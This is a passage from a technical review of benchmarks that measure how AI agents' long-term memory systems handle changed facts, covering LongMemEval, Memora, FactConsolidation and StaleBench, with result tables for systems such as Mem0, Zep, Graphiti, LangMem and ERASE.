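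A longer version, LongMemEval-M, uses the same questions with histories of roughly 1.5 million tokens, too long even for a million-token context window. MemStrata scored 85.4% on it. Most of the drop from the shorter version came from questions that combine sessions or depend on dates, while the number of correct answers about updated facts fell only from 74 to 71.

Jiang and colleagues did test the other problems. They ranked six systems on LoCoMo by F1 and by a language model's grades, using three different prompts for the grading. They describe a serious mismatch between the two measures, but no system's rank differed by more than one place between them. The choice of prompt changed which system came first. Nemori won under its own developers' prompt, and MAGMA won under the other two. Three of the survey's authors also developed MAGMA, whose prompt was one of those two.

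Replacing GPT-4o-mini with the small Qwen 2.5 3B cut Nemori's score from 0.781 to 0.447. The share of memory operations with badly formatted output rose from 17.9% to 30.4%. Jiang and colleagues argue that such errors corrupt the memory, but they counted errors the program could recover from. The lower score may mostly reflect that the smaller model is worse at answering questions from the stored memories.

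The systems also varied widely in speed and token use. A-MEM took 15 hours to build its memory, and Nemori used seven million tokens. MemoryOS took 32 seconds to answer a question, compared with 1.7 seconds for a model reading the full history.

### What maintenance costs

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?*, compared 12 memory systems. The table gives their results on LongMemEval's updated facts, an overall answer-quality score from 0 to 100, and the average time per question, including a share of the time spent building the memory:

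| System | Updated facts | Overall quality | Seconds per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zep | 44.4% | Over 84 | 155.1 |
| Cognee | 37.8% | Over 84 | 116.5 |
| MemoryOS | 35.6% | 82.0 | 28.6 |
| MemTree | 31.1% | 63.5 | 15.9 |
| A-MEM | 26.7% | 57.7 | 17.9 |
| LightMem | 15.6% | 48.3 | 3.7 |
| Mem0 | 15.6% | 21.4 | 35.9 |

A model with the full history scored 20.0% on updated facts. The percentages are low partly because an answer counted only if it contained the reference wording. They are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests that the test had 45 questions and that Zep answered just three more correctly than Cognee. Still, Zep answered 20 correctly and Mem0 seven, which is better evidence for dated graphs than Zep's own tests provided.

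Zhou and colleagues conclude that the work needed to update a memory store depends mainly on how much of the store each write touches. MemTree arranges memories in a tree and updates only the summaries above a new entry. If Maya's address changed, MemTree would not update the branches about her other interests. Systems that reorganise a whole graph or keep several databases in sync do more work for every message, and that work increases as the store grows.

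The paper's tests of individual components also support keeping the original text. When LightMem stored summaries instead of Maya-style user messages, its F1 on LoCoMo fell from 38.9 to 15.6. Stricter rules for merging records in MemoryOS raised F1 by only 0.3 points, too little to show that careful merging helps. Two of the paper's authors work for the company behind MemOS, which the paper also tested.

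### Months of changes

Uddin and colleagues built Memora to test memories that keep changing. It simulates ten users over a week, a month and a quarter. Over a quarter, each user has about 2,000 sessions and nearly 1,200 changes to what an agent should remember, 37% of them updates or deletions. To answer the test questions, an agent has to recall facts, reason about them or recommend something.

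Each question has a list of current information that the answer should include and outdated information that it should leave out. The score, called Forgetting-Aware Memory Accuracy (FAMA), combines them:

$$\text{FAMA} = \max(0,\ \text{MPA} - \lambda(1-\text{FAA}))$$

MPA is the share of required items the answer includes, and FAA is the share of outdated items it avoids. The weight $\lambda$ is the number of outdated items divided by the total number of items. Suppose that in June the answer should include York and avoid Leeds, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. "York" scores 1, "York or Leeds" scores 0.5, and "Leeds" scores 0. A test that checked only for the current value would give "York or Leeds" full marks.

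The table shows average scores before the penalty and the points the penalty removed. Each score is a sum across the three kinds of question, with a maximum of 300. The agents are six memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. The models tested on their own received as much of the history as fitted in their context windows. The figures are for runs without reasoning.

| | Week | Month | Quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
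| Agents, before the penalty | 146.6 | 108.0 | 103.1 |
| Agents, penalty | 18.2 | 24.6 | 29.5 |
| Models alone, before the penalty | 111.8 | 97.6 | 92.0 |
| Models alone, penalty | 32.6 | 26.3 | 17.8 |

The agents relied more on outdated information as their histories grew. The penalty for this lowered their scores by about an eighth after a week and by more than a quarter after three months. A-MEM's penalty rose the most, from 9.1 points to 37.9, which is consistent with its design, since it keeps every message without marking which one is current. The models' penalty fell, but only because more of the old information no longer fit in their context windows.

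For each task, Uddin and colleagues also examined 25 wrong answers from the best agent. Outdated memories caused 16 of the 25 bad recommendations. One agent suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved on from non-fiction to contemporary novels. For recall and reasoning, the main problem was that the agent retrieved only some of the facts it needed.

Genies' *When Memory Spans Months*, a post from the company where several of the researchers work, also tests newer models on one simulated user. Claude Fable 5 scored 22 to 25 out of 100 on recall over a quarter, about the same as the older models. That test didn't include memory agents, and all six agents in the main study used GPT-4o-mini to answer, so a stronger model might avoid using some of the outdated information they retrieved.

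## FactConsolidation: tests with long lists of contradicted facts

LoCoMo barely tests updating, and LongMemEval has only 78 questions about it. *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions* (Hu, Wang and McAuley, 2025) introduces FactConsolidation, a test in which most questions concern a fact that a later statement contradicts. It is part of a benchmark called MemoryAgentBench, which also tests whether agents can find a passage in a long text, learn a task from examples and understand a whole novel. In every test, a program sends the system the text in pieces, with an instruction to memorise them, and then asks questions.

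### How the test works

The facts come from MQuAKE, a dataset that pairs true facts with false rewrites to test edits to the knowledge in a model's weights. Hu and colleagues put these pairs into a long numbered list and always gave the rewrite the higher number. In one list, statement 158 gives New Delhi as the capital of India and statement 341 gives Grosseto, a town in Italy. In the prompt, they told the model to treat higher-numbered facts as newer, to use the newest fact when facts conflict, and to answer from the list even when the list is wrong about the real world.

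The four lists have about 6,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 262,000 tokens, and the longest contains 18,332 statements. Each list comes with 100 single-hop questions and 100 multi-hop questions, which require following a chain of facts. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

With invented facts about Maya, part of a list might look like this:

| Number | Statement |
| --- | --- |
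| 14 | Maya lives in the city of Leeds. |
| 52 | The mayor of Leeds is Priya Shah. |
| 90 | The mayor of York is Anna Bell. |
| 231 | Maya lives in the city of York. |
| 377 | The mayor of York is Tom Hart. |

A single-hop question would be "In which city does Maya live?" The answer is York, because statement 231 is newer than statement 14. A multi-hop question would be "Who is the mayor of the city where Maya lives?" The answer is Tom Hart, from statements 231 and 377. A system that uses statement 14 instead of 231 will answer Priya Shah. Nothing it reads next will reveal the mistake, because the list does name her as mayor of Leeds.

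Hu and colleagues call the skill "selective forgetting", but a system can get full marks without forgetting anything. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) points out that the test checks whether a system can find the newer fact, not whether it can remove the old one.

### From 7% to 41% on multi-hop questions

The original tests used models from 2024 and early 2025. These are the percentages of correct answers on the longest list, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader for all the search and memory systems:

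| Approach | System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model reads the list | GPT-4o | 60 | 5 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 5 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43 | 2 |
| Keyword search | BM25 | 48 | 3 |
| Embedding search | Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 29 | 3 |
| Graph search | HippoRAG-v2 | 54 | 5 |
| Stored facts or graphs | Cognee | 28 | 3 |
| | Mem0 | 18 | 2 |
| | Zep | 7 | 3 |
| The agent manages its notes | MemGPT | 28 | 3 |

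No system scored above 7% on multi-hop questions. BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the question, beat every system in the table that was designed to update memories. But the set-up put those systems at a disadvantage. Mem0, Zep and Cognee received the list in pieces of 4,096 tokens, so each had to extract facts from roughly 280 statements at once. Zep also relies on dates to close old edges, and the list has only serial numbers. The scores are therefore poor evidence of how these systems handle ordinary conversation.

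The models were much less accurate on longer lists. On the shortest list, GPT-4o answered 92% of single-hop and 28% of multi-hop questions correctly. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 100% and 80% on that list, but only 61% and 14% on the next-longer list. The longest list doesn't fit in GPT-4o's context window, and the program discards the earliest pieces when the window is full, so missing text probably explains part of GPT-4o's drop on that list.

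Later results on the longest list are much better. The version of the paper published at ICLR 2026 also tests GPT-5-mini. *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) uses an ordinary program that keeps the newest version of each fact and answers without a language model. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (Reddy and Challaram, 2026) uses GPT-4o to find the matching statements and code to choose the newest.

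| Method | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini reads the list | 78 | 28 |
| Program without a language model | 88 | 36 |
| GPT-4o finds statements, code chooses | 93 | 41 |

Current frontier models might do even better. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, because the newer models they considered exceeded their budget. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 90% on single-hop questions and 60% on multi-hop questions across all four lists.

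### One stale link spoils the chain

A multi-hop answer is right only if every link is right. If a system picks the current value at each link with probability $p$, and its errors are independent, it gets all $n$ links right with probability $p^n$. With GPT-4o-mini, Reddy and Challaram's method scored 82% on single-hop questions from the longest list. It split multi-hop questions into 2.56 links on average, so the expected multi-hop score is about $0.82^{2.56}$, or 60%, but the actual score was 27%.

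Some of the remaining loss comes from failing to find the links. The question about Maya's mayor doesn't mention York, so an ordinary search is unlikely to return statement 377. Reddy and Challaram's program avoids this by answering one link at a time and putting each answer into the next question. But any early mistake carries into the later questions, and most of the program's failures began with a wrong answer at the first link.

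The answer key also contains errors. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 67 of the 800 questions have a reference answer that depends on a statement the list later replaces. One question asks for the capital of the country where the footballer Rogério Ceni's sport began. The chain of facts leads to India, whose newest capital in the list is Grosseto, but the reference answer is New Delhi. These errors probably occur because MQuAKE's edits were meant for separate questions. When one list combines them all, an edit for one question can change a fact that another depends on.

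On the longest list, 34 of the 100 multi-hop questions have this fault, so a system that followed the rule perfectly would score only about 66%. Reddy and Challaram's 41% should be compared with that figure. The task is still hard for models that read the whole list. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's program solved 36 multi-hop questions on the longest list, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 4 of those right.

### When the old fact is in the prompt too

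A wrong answer can mean that the search missed the newest statement, or that the model received it but used the old one. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, separated these two causes on single-hop questions. They ranked the statements in the shortest list with BM25 and gave the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as many as fitted within a fixed number of tokens. These always included the newest statement.

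| Evidence, in tokens | Statements | Correct, of 74 with an old version | Correct, of 26 without | Total correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | about 4 | 19 | 26 | 45% |
| 128 | about 9 | 15 | 25 | 40% |
| 256 | about 17 | 12 | 24 | 36% |
| 512 | about 34 | 9 | 23 | 32% |

Retrieving more text made the answers worse, even though the search had already found everything the model needed. Nearly all the errors came from questions about facts that had an old version. The old statement was present however much text was retrieved, so the drop in accuracy from 45% to 32% must come from the extra text, which seems to make it harder to choose between the two versions. On the 32,000-token list, accuracy fell from 69% to 58% between the smallest and largest amounts of text.

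In a second experiment, Poikarayil and colleagues measured the effect of including the old statement. For each of the 74 questions, they gave the model the newest version of the statement and three unrelated facts, then replaced one unrelated fact with the old version. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6%, and that of the larger, newer Qwen3-14B fell from 100% to 87.8%. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the old value, although the prompt included the rule that statements with higher numbers replace those with lower ones. Murshed's StaleBench includes a larger comparison of this kind.

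The old values in this test are often true in the real world, which may account for much of the effect. One list first names Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, which is correct, and later names Thomas Kyd. A model that answers Beaumarchais may be relying on what it learned in training. It did not learn Maya's address in training, so an old address might cause fewer errors.

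Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, used personal facts such as room bookings. In one scenario, the prompt contains a current calendar entry for Room B and an old note that mentions Room A. They tested four sizes of Qwen3 and varied the note to make it look more current. The table shows how often each model followed the note, and how much a newer date alone added:

| Parameters | Plain old note | Most convincing version | Effect of a newer date |
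| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% | +26 points |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% | +15 points |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% | +52 points |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% | +56 points |

The larger models ignored the plain note but were easier to mislead with a wrong date, because they read dates more accurately and sensibly trusted the later one. Dating the note one day after the calendar entry was enough to mislead them, and a larger gap made little difference.

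Information about each record's status helped all four models, but the two smallest still made many mistakes. When Hu and Ramachandran settled the conflict before prompting the model, all four answered almost perfectly. A small model therefore benefits most when another part of the system chooses the current value.

### Choosing the newest value in code

Telling a model to prefer later statements doesn't help much. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that when Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini this instruction, its single-hop score rose from 36% to 40% and its multi-hop score fell from 5% to 4%.

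Reddy and Challaram first called their paper *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*. Their program retrieves ten statements with BM25, and a language model lists every one that matches the question, without choosing between them. Code then picks the statement with the highest number. To find out which step helped, they also had a model make the final choice from the same kind of list. These are the single-hop scores with GPT-4o-mini:

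| Method | Longest list | Average of four lists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model answers directly | 61% | 67.2% |
| The model lists matches, then chooses | 82% | 76.0% |
| The model lists matches, code chooses | 82% | 78.0% |

Most of the gain came from listing the matches first, and choosing among them in code added only two points. The original title therefore overstated the code's contribution. When there were at least two candidates, though, code chose correctly 95.6% of the time and the model 89.8%. Code also makes the same choice every time, and a developer can check how it works.

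Cui, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTxn*, apply the rule before the reader gets any evidence. MemTxn keeps every version of a fact, groups the versions under a key, and passes on only the newest. When asked about the film director Cédric Klapisch's citizenship, a reader given both "France" and "Malaysia" answered France. With MemTxn it received only Malaysia, the newer value, and answered correctly. The table gives F1 scores with GPT-5.4 as the reader, averaged over the four lists:

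| System | Single-hop | Multi-hop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Embedding search | 59.0 | 5.5 |
| Zep | 50.6 | 11.9 |
| A-MEM | 75.6 | 9.1 |
| MemTxn | 84.0 | 14.7 |

Removing old versions of facts helps much less with multi-hop questions because the system still has to find the next fact in the chain. On the longest list, Zep averaged 27 here across both kinds of question, far above the 5 it averaged in Hu and colleagues' original tests, although the two teams scored answers differently.

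The rule is easy to program for FactConsolidation because the statements follow templates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's program used 35 sentence patterns to recognise 98.6% of the statements in the three longer lists. A program can easily tell that two statements are about the same fact when every statement about Maya's home begins "Maya lives in the city of". In conversation, Maya might mention a new postcode or complain about the York traffic, and the program would need a language model to work out which stored fact her remark related to.

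This may be why the gains don't carry over to ordinary chat. When Reddy and Challaram tried their method on 45 of LongMemEval's questions about updated facts, it answered 26 correctly, while a model reading the same kind of search results directly answered 29. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the result shows no advantage for their method.

### When the newest statement is wrong

The FactConsolidation prompt defines the newest statement as the correct one. An ICLR reviewer called the task "boutique" and "somewhat fabricated". Hu and colleagues replied that it's very hard to build a realistic history of more than 100,000 tokens with exact answers about what is out of date.

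Newest-wins would give the right city after each of Maya's three messages. But suppose one of these arrives in August, when she is living in Leeds:

| New information | Home under newest-wins | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maya writes "I live at the office now" during a busy week | The office | She was joking |
| The agent imports an email from June that gives her York address | York | The report arrived late |
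| A colleague says Maya has moved to Hull | Hull | The colleague meant another Maya |

Using the date of the email instead of its arrival time would fix the second case, but not the others. MemTxn also checks, before storing each update, that the words of the new value appear in the same order in the source. That would catch a value the extractor had invented, but the joke would pass because Maya did write it. Cui and colleagues state that their rule doesn't establish what is true.

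One P-Mem test uses two conflicting reports with no sign of which is newer. Qin and Lu note that a last-write-wins store would be right only by chance in this case. It would also present a single value as certain, with no hint to the reader that the reports disagreed.

*LatticeMind* (2026), a design for memory shared by several agents, first compares the strength of the evidence. It uses recency only to break ties, and a language model only if recency fails to break them. Under such a rule, Maya's own statement could outweigh her colleague's, but the joke would still be a problem because it also came from her.

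An agent can also ask for information to resolve a conflict. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) tests models on conflicts that their stored memories can't settle. It scores whether a model notices the conflict, considers where it came from, expresses suitable doubt and asks for the missing information, and the models did worst at asking.

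## StaleBench: measuring how often old values come back

Unlike FactConsolidation, StaleBench uses facts that really changed. Murshed, who built it, scores the search results separately from the reader's answers. In one test, a method put the current value first for 99% of the questions, but the reader still got two-thirds of them wrong.

### The cyclist who changed teams

The facts come from TempLAMA, a dataset that uses Wikidata to list each fact's value for each year from 2010 to 2020. Murshed kept the 892 facts that had one value at a time and changed at least once, such as a player's team, a politician's office or a company's owner, and used 424 of them to tune the methods and 468 to test them.

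A program turns each value into a sentence and sends the sentences to the memory system in date order. The test facts produce 995 sentences. The program then asks for the current value of each fact. The value that held in the final year counts as correct, so no judge has to decide what is current.

Murshed gives the example of an agent that stores "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and later "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies", two facts about the cyclist's team. The question "Which team does Peter Sagan play for now?" names neither team, so both sentences match it about equally well, and small differences in wording decide which ranks first. The date doesn't affect the ranking because the program stores it separately from the text that similarity search compares.

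### Scoring a list of results

Suppose someone asks in late June where Maya lives now, and the search returns these five records:

1. Maya lives in Leeds.
2. Maya has moved to York.
3. Maya ordered a bicycle chain.
4. Priya lives in Hull.
5. Maya prefers tea to coffee.

Three of the measures describe the first result. It counts towards current@1 if it gives the current value, as stale if it gives an old value of the right fact, and as a miss if it concerns another fact. Two more describe the whole list: current@5 is 1 if the current value is anywhere in the top five, and contamination@5 is 1 if the top five contain both the current value and an old one. The table shows the scores for this list and for three changes to it:

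| Results | current@1 | Stale | Miss | current@5 | contamination@5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As listed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| York moved to the top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Leeds record deleted | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| York record deleted | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Contamination is meaningless on its own because deleting the right answer also brings it down to zero, as the last row shows. Murshed therefore always reports contamination with current@1 or current@5, averaging each over all the questions.

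When an old value becomes true again, any record of it counts as current. In July, Maya's January record would count as a correct result for her home because she is living there again, even though she lived elsewhere in between.

### Reordering by date

When every statement used full names, plain similarity search returned a stale value first for 53.0% of questions, and its current@1 was 0.464. That score is close to chance, because the facts have 2.1 values on average and a random choice would be right about 48% of the time. BM25, the keyword formula, did slightly worse at 0.400.

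A simple fix is to take the two most similar records and put the newer one first, which raised current@1 to 0.925. Adding a recency bonus to the similarity score, somewhat like the ranking in *Generative Agents*, gave only 0.784.

Reordering works best for facts that have changed only once. On the 45 facts with three or more values, current@1 was 0.533, because the two most similar records may both be old. After Maya's July message, for example, the search might return the January and June records, and the newer of those has the old value, York. Reordering also leaves old values in the list, so for 97.4% of questions the top five still contained both a current and an old value.

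### Recognising the same fact under a shorter name

Overwriting removes old values from the store, but only if the program can tell that two statements concern the same fact. Murshed compared several ways of doing this:

- Similarity matching treats a new statement as an update to the closest stored one if their cosine similarity is high enough. The tuned threshold was 0.60.
- Exact-name matching uses a list of full names. Two statements that contain the same name count as the same fact.
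- Approximate name matching compares three-letter sequences. "Ebrard" has four of them, all of which are among the 12 in "Marcelo Ebrard", so the overlap is 4/12, or 0.33. The program picks the listed name with the most overlap, provided it exceeds a minimum.
- Perfect matching takes the answer from the test's own labels, which no real system could do.

With full names throughout, exact-name matching scored 0.972, almost the same as perfect matching at 0.979. But people rarely repeat a full name. Murshed therefore ran the test again with short forms such as "Ebrard" or "M. Ebrard" in later statements, wherever the name allowed one:

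| Method | current@1, full names | current@1, short names | contamination@5, short names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity search, nothing overwritten | 0.464 | 0.111 | 0.882 |
| The same, reordered by date | 0.925 | 0.737 | 0.882 |
| Overwriting, similarity matching | 0.859 | 0.513 | 0.261 |
| Overwriting, exact names | 0.972 | 0.169 | 0.784 |
| Overwriting, approximate names | 0.968 | 0.714 | 0.032 |
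| Overwriting, approximate names, also applied to the question | 0.989 | 0.831 | 0.034 |
| Overwriting, perfect matching | 0.979 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

Exact-name matching fell to 0.169 because "Ebrard" doesn't contain "Marcelo Ebrard", so the program stores the newer statement as a separate fact. This left 89% of the facts spread over several records. The search usually returns the old record first because it has the full name used in the question.

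Perfect matching's score fell too, although it never kept an old value. The one record it kept often used the short name, and the search didn't always connect that with the full name in the question. The fairest measure of the harm from poor same-fact detection is therefore how far each method scored below perfect matching. With short names, exact-name matching scored 66 points lower, similarity matching 31 and approximate-name matching 11.

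Applying the approximate matcher to the question as well closed that gap without any language-model calls. However, the list of names contained only the 468 entries needed, and when it grew to 2,995, the method fell 20 points behind perfect matching. The method also can't link nicknames such as "VR46" to Valentino Rossi without a table of known aliases.

A false match does more damage than a missed one when the program overwrites old records. Similarity matching replaced the wrong fact 73 times in 995 statements, and 26 facts disappeared from the store altogether. Marking records as invalid would have kept those facts. With good name matching, marking them invalid was exactly as accurate as overwriting, but the store held about twice as many records.

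Murshed also tried a language model, GLM-4.6. For each new statement, it received the four most similar records and had to pick which, if any, was about the same fact. It scored 0.846 with full names and 0.459 with short ones, below similarity matching in both cases. The right record was usually among the four, but the model often matched the statement to none of them. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the model had no list of names.

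Language models can also make the opposite mistake and file a message under the wrong attribute. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* tested four models on assigning keys to reworded messages. The models missed 5 to 25 keys each, while a fixed rule missed 245. But they filed between 13 and 93 messages under the wrong attribute of the right person or project, such as a meeting's room under its time, which the rule never did. A misfiled message can retire an unrelated, correct fact. The rule produced a prompt with the current value and no wrong ones for 78% of questions, compared with 56% to 64% for the models.

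That kind of error rarely occurs in StaleBench because its 468 test facts concern 467 different people and organisations, so the name alone is nearly enough to identify the fact. Maya's agent may hold hundreds of facts about one person, and matching by name alone would treat a fact about her home and a fact about her bicycle as the same fact. A test in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* is a better guide to her case. It used real LongMemEval questions and let models invent the keys. The best methods gave the old and new statements the same key in only two of 32 updates.

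### The same first result, but different answers

Two of Murshed's methods match the name in the question to the list, collect that name's records and put the newest first. They differ only in that one overwrites old records as new statements arrive, while the other keeps everything. When the questions used full names, both methods returned the same first result for all 468 questions.

Murshed then gave each method's top five results to two readers, Qwen 2.5 14B and GLM-4.6. The last four columns show the share of questions they answered correctly:

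| Method | current@1 | contamination@5 | Qwen | GLM | Qwen, years shown | GLM, years shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwrites old records | 0.989 | 0.000 | 0.983 | 0.979 | 0.983 | 0.972 |
| Keeps every record | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.327 | 0.684 | 0.983 | 0.957 |

Since the first result was always the same, the 66-point gap with Qwen must come from the other four results. Neither current@1 nor current@5 would have predicted the gap, because current@1 gives both methods the same score and current@5 slightly favours the method that keeps everything, which never loses the current value.

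The size of the gap depends on the order of the statements. When Murshed gave Qwen only the current statement, it answered 99.1% of questions correctly. That fell to 85.0% when one old statement came before the current one, and to 31.4% when it came after. Qwen mostly answered from whichever statement came last. GLM was less sensitive to the order, with 63.7% correct when the old statement came first and 59.2% when it came last, but both scores were much worse than with the current statement alone.

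This also explains why reordering by date lowered Qwen's accuracy from 55.8% to 32.9% even though it doubled current@1. Moving the current value to the top leaves the old ones closer to the question at the end of the prompt. When Murshed reversed the list, accuracy rose to 70.3%. Overwriting gave the same answers in either order.

Much of this is due to missing dates. A model that receives "Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" without dates cannot determine which is newer, so choosing the last one is a reasonable guess. With the method that keeps everything, adding the year to each statement raised Qwen's accuracy from 32.7% to 98.3%. If a system already stores reliable dates, including them in the prompt is much less work than redesigning the store.

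Old values can still cause errors when the order is clear. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave models lists in which 46 keys each changed value between 3 and 400 times, then asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates doubled. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that earlier values interfered with recalling later ones more than the reverse in all 39 models tested. Both results are compatible with Murshed's, because StaleBench facts rarely have more than two values. A fact that changes every day, such as a stock level, could be much harder for a reader to get right, even with dates.

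### When dates can be relied on

A program can use the date on a statement or the order in which statements arrive to decide which is newer. Murshed scrambled each in turn and measured current@1:

| Method | Both correct | Dates scrambled | Arrival order scrambled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity search, reordered by date | 0.925 | 0.484 | 0.925 |
| Overwriting with the latest arrival, exact names | 0.972 | 0.972 | 0.472 |
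| Overwriting only if the date is newer, exact names | 0.972 | 0.488 | 0.972 |

Each method fails when the information it relies on is wrong, and none worked when both kinds were scrambled. In a milder, more realistic version, the last two values of a quarter of the facts arrived in the wrong order, and the score for overwriting with the latest arrival fell from 0.972 to 0.729. Its contamination stayed at zero because only the old value was left in the store. A reader given only that value has no sign that it is outdated, and in Murshed's test both readers got every such question wrong.

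The date also has to be when the fact was true, not when the agent imported it. Mem0 doesn't return that date, so its users have to store it themselves to apply this fix.

A small reader may not make good use of dates either. In *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, a reader based on Qwen 2 7B was told to use the most recent dated line in its prompt, and its accuracy rose only from 62.9% to 65.4%. It reached 84.2% when the search returned only current facts. Correct dates were nearly enough for Murshed's two larger readers, but Hu and Ramachandran found that wrong dates can mislead a larger model.

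### Mem0, Graphiti, LangMem and ERASE

Murshed ran three existing memory systems and a reconstruction of ERASE on 150 of the test facts, which produce 329 statements. Either Qwen 2.5 14B or GLM-4.6 made the update decisions, and Qwen was always the reader. The table scores memories by the content of their text. The reader columns give the share of correct answers when the prompt had no dates.

| System | Updating model | current@1 | contamination@5 | Reader, full names | Reader, short names |
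| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity search | – | 0.460 | 0.973 | 0.573 | 0.427 |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | Qwen | 0.573 | 0.593 | 0.720 | 0.500 |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | Qwen | 0.480 | 0.947 | 0.627 | 0.580 |
| Graphiti, as installed | Qwen | 0.347 | 0.947 | 0.593 | 0.433 |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | Qwen | 0.833 | 0.120 | 0.893 | 0.773 |
| LangMem | Qwen | 0.773 | 0.173 | 0.833 | 0.600 |
| LangMem | GLM | 0.147 | 0.753 | 0.613 | 0.413 |
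| ERASE | Qwen | 0.860 | 0.100 | 0.867 | 0.807 |
| ERASE | GLM | 0.953 | 0.060 | 0.980 | 0.813 |
| Approximate names, also applied to the question | – | 1.000 | 0.007 | 1.000 | 0.920 |

The older release of Mem0, which still chose between adding, updating and deleting memories, made 149 updates and 31 deletions. Its current@1 was 0.913 when each memory was judged by the statement that last updated it, but 0.573 when judged by its text. Updates that left the old text in place inflated the first score.

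With GLM, the same release stored almost nothing. Its standard prompt is for extracting facts about the user, and GLM followed this instruction strictly, extracting nothing from 307 of the 329 statements about public figures and organisations. The instruction would suit Maya's messages better than this test. With a prompt that allowed facts about anyone, current@1 with GLM rose to 0.793.

The newer release, which only adds, turned the 329 statements into 857 memories. Murshed then matched the returned memories to names and kept only the newest for each, which raised the reader's accuracy from 62.7% to 99.3%. This supports Mem0's argument that a store can keep everything and sort it out at search time. It's an easy case, though, because each name has only one fact and the newest value is always right.

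**Graphiti** did well at invalidation, the difficult part, marking 157 edges invalid in a stream with 179 real replacements. But its default search ignores the invalidations, so it ranked an invalid edge above a valid one for 96 of the 150 questions. Putting the valid edges first raised current@1 from 0.347 to 0.833 with no further model calls. A stronger updating model barely changed either score. Developers can avoid most of this problem by switching on Graphiti's search filter for validity.

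**LangMem** comes from LangChain, which makes tools for building agents. According to LangChain's *Memory API Reference*, LangMem searches for stored memories similar to the new conversation, then uses a language model to select what to insert or change. Deletion is off by default in the basic version and on by default in the version that manages a store directly. In an example from LangChain's *LangMem SDK for agent long-term memory*, an old value survives an update. The store first records that Alice manages a machine-learning team, then that Bob now leads it, and ends up with both statements.

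Murshed tested LangMem with deletion turned off. With Qwen, it usually corrected the old memory but also inserted a new one, so the store grew as fast as if it had kept everything. It added guesses too, such as that the user was probably interested in cycling.

GLM's memories were closer to biographies. One listed a motorcycle racer's teams from 2000 to 2021, with the years for each. In 72% of cases, the first memory returned contained both the current value and an old one. A quarter of them also included years after 2020, which were not in the statements, so GLM must have added information from its training. For example, it added Sagan's move to TotalEnergies, which happened after the test data ends.

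The reader's 61.3% is therefore partly unfair to LangMem, because an answer that is right today can be wrong for 2020. A dated history would also help Maya if she asked where she lived in March. But a memory store is hard to check if it mixes what a user said with what a model had already learned.

For each new statement, Murshed's version of **ERASE** retrieves the five nearest facts and asks the model to keep, rewrite or delete each one. Its results with GLM were the best of the four, with a current@1 of 0.953 and a reader accuracy of 98.0%. It used one model call per statement, compared with Graphiti's 3.9.

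When Qwen made the decisions, the same procedure deleted facts about people the new statement didn't mention. The search found no version of 20 of the 150 facts, compared with two for GLM. The original ERASE would have kept those facts and marked them false, so the permanent loss comes partly from Murshed's reconstruction, but the mistaken judgements would be a problem in either version.

Short names hurt every system. ERASE's current@1 with GLM fell to 0.713 because a statement about "Ebrard" often didn't retrieve the old record about "Marcelo Ebrard", so the model couldn't edit it.

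### Newest is always right

StaleBench's sentences follow templates, as FactConsolidation's do, and its dates include only the year. The systems test is also small, with only 150 facts, so each question is worth 0.7 points. It tested each system with only one reader.

Both readers are much weaker than current frontier models. Better models would probably make fewer mistakes when the statements are dated, but they can't work out the order of two undated statements unless they already know the answer. Without any stored statements, Qwen answered 8.8% of the questions and GLM 24.4%, using only what they had learned in training. A frontier model could probably answer many more this way, which would make StaleBench a weaker test of its memory, though it still wouldn't know Maya's address from training.

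In the main tests, the last value to arrive is always the current one. Murshed left out corrections and ambiguous updates, and no fact in the main set has two values at once. A larger version with 2,904 facts includes some that do. Maya's weekday flat in York and weekend house in Leeds would be an example. On this version, a store that overwrote old values to keep one record per fact returned 89% of the values that were still valid, even with perfect matching. A search that kept everything and favoured recent records returned 94%.

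*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests these situations. Some of its simulated users contradict a fixed fact, such as their birthplace, and the system should keep the earlier value. Others have preferences that depend on the situation, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening, and the system should keep both. The six memory systems tested had uneven strengths across these conflicts and ordinary updates. Even when a system answered correctly, it often hadn't retrieved the right memory or ranked it highly.

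## STALE and MEME: facts that change by implication

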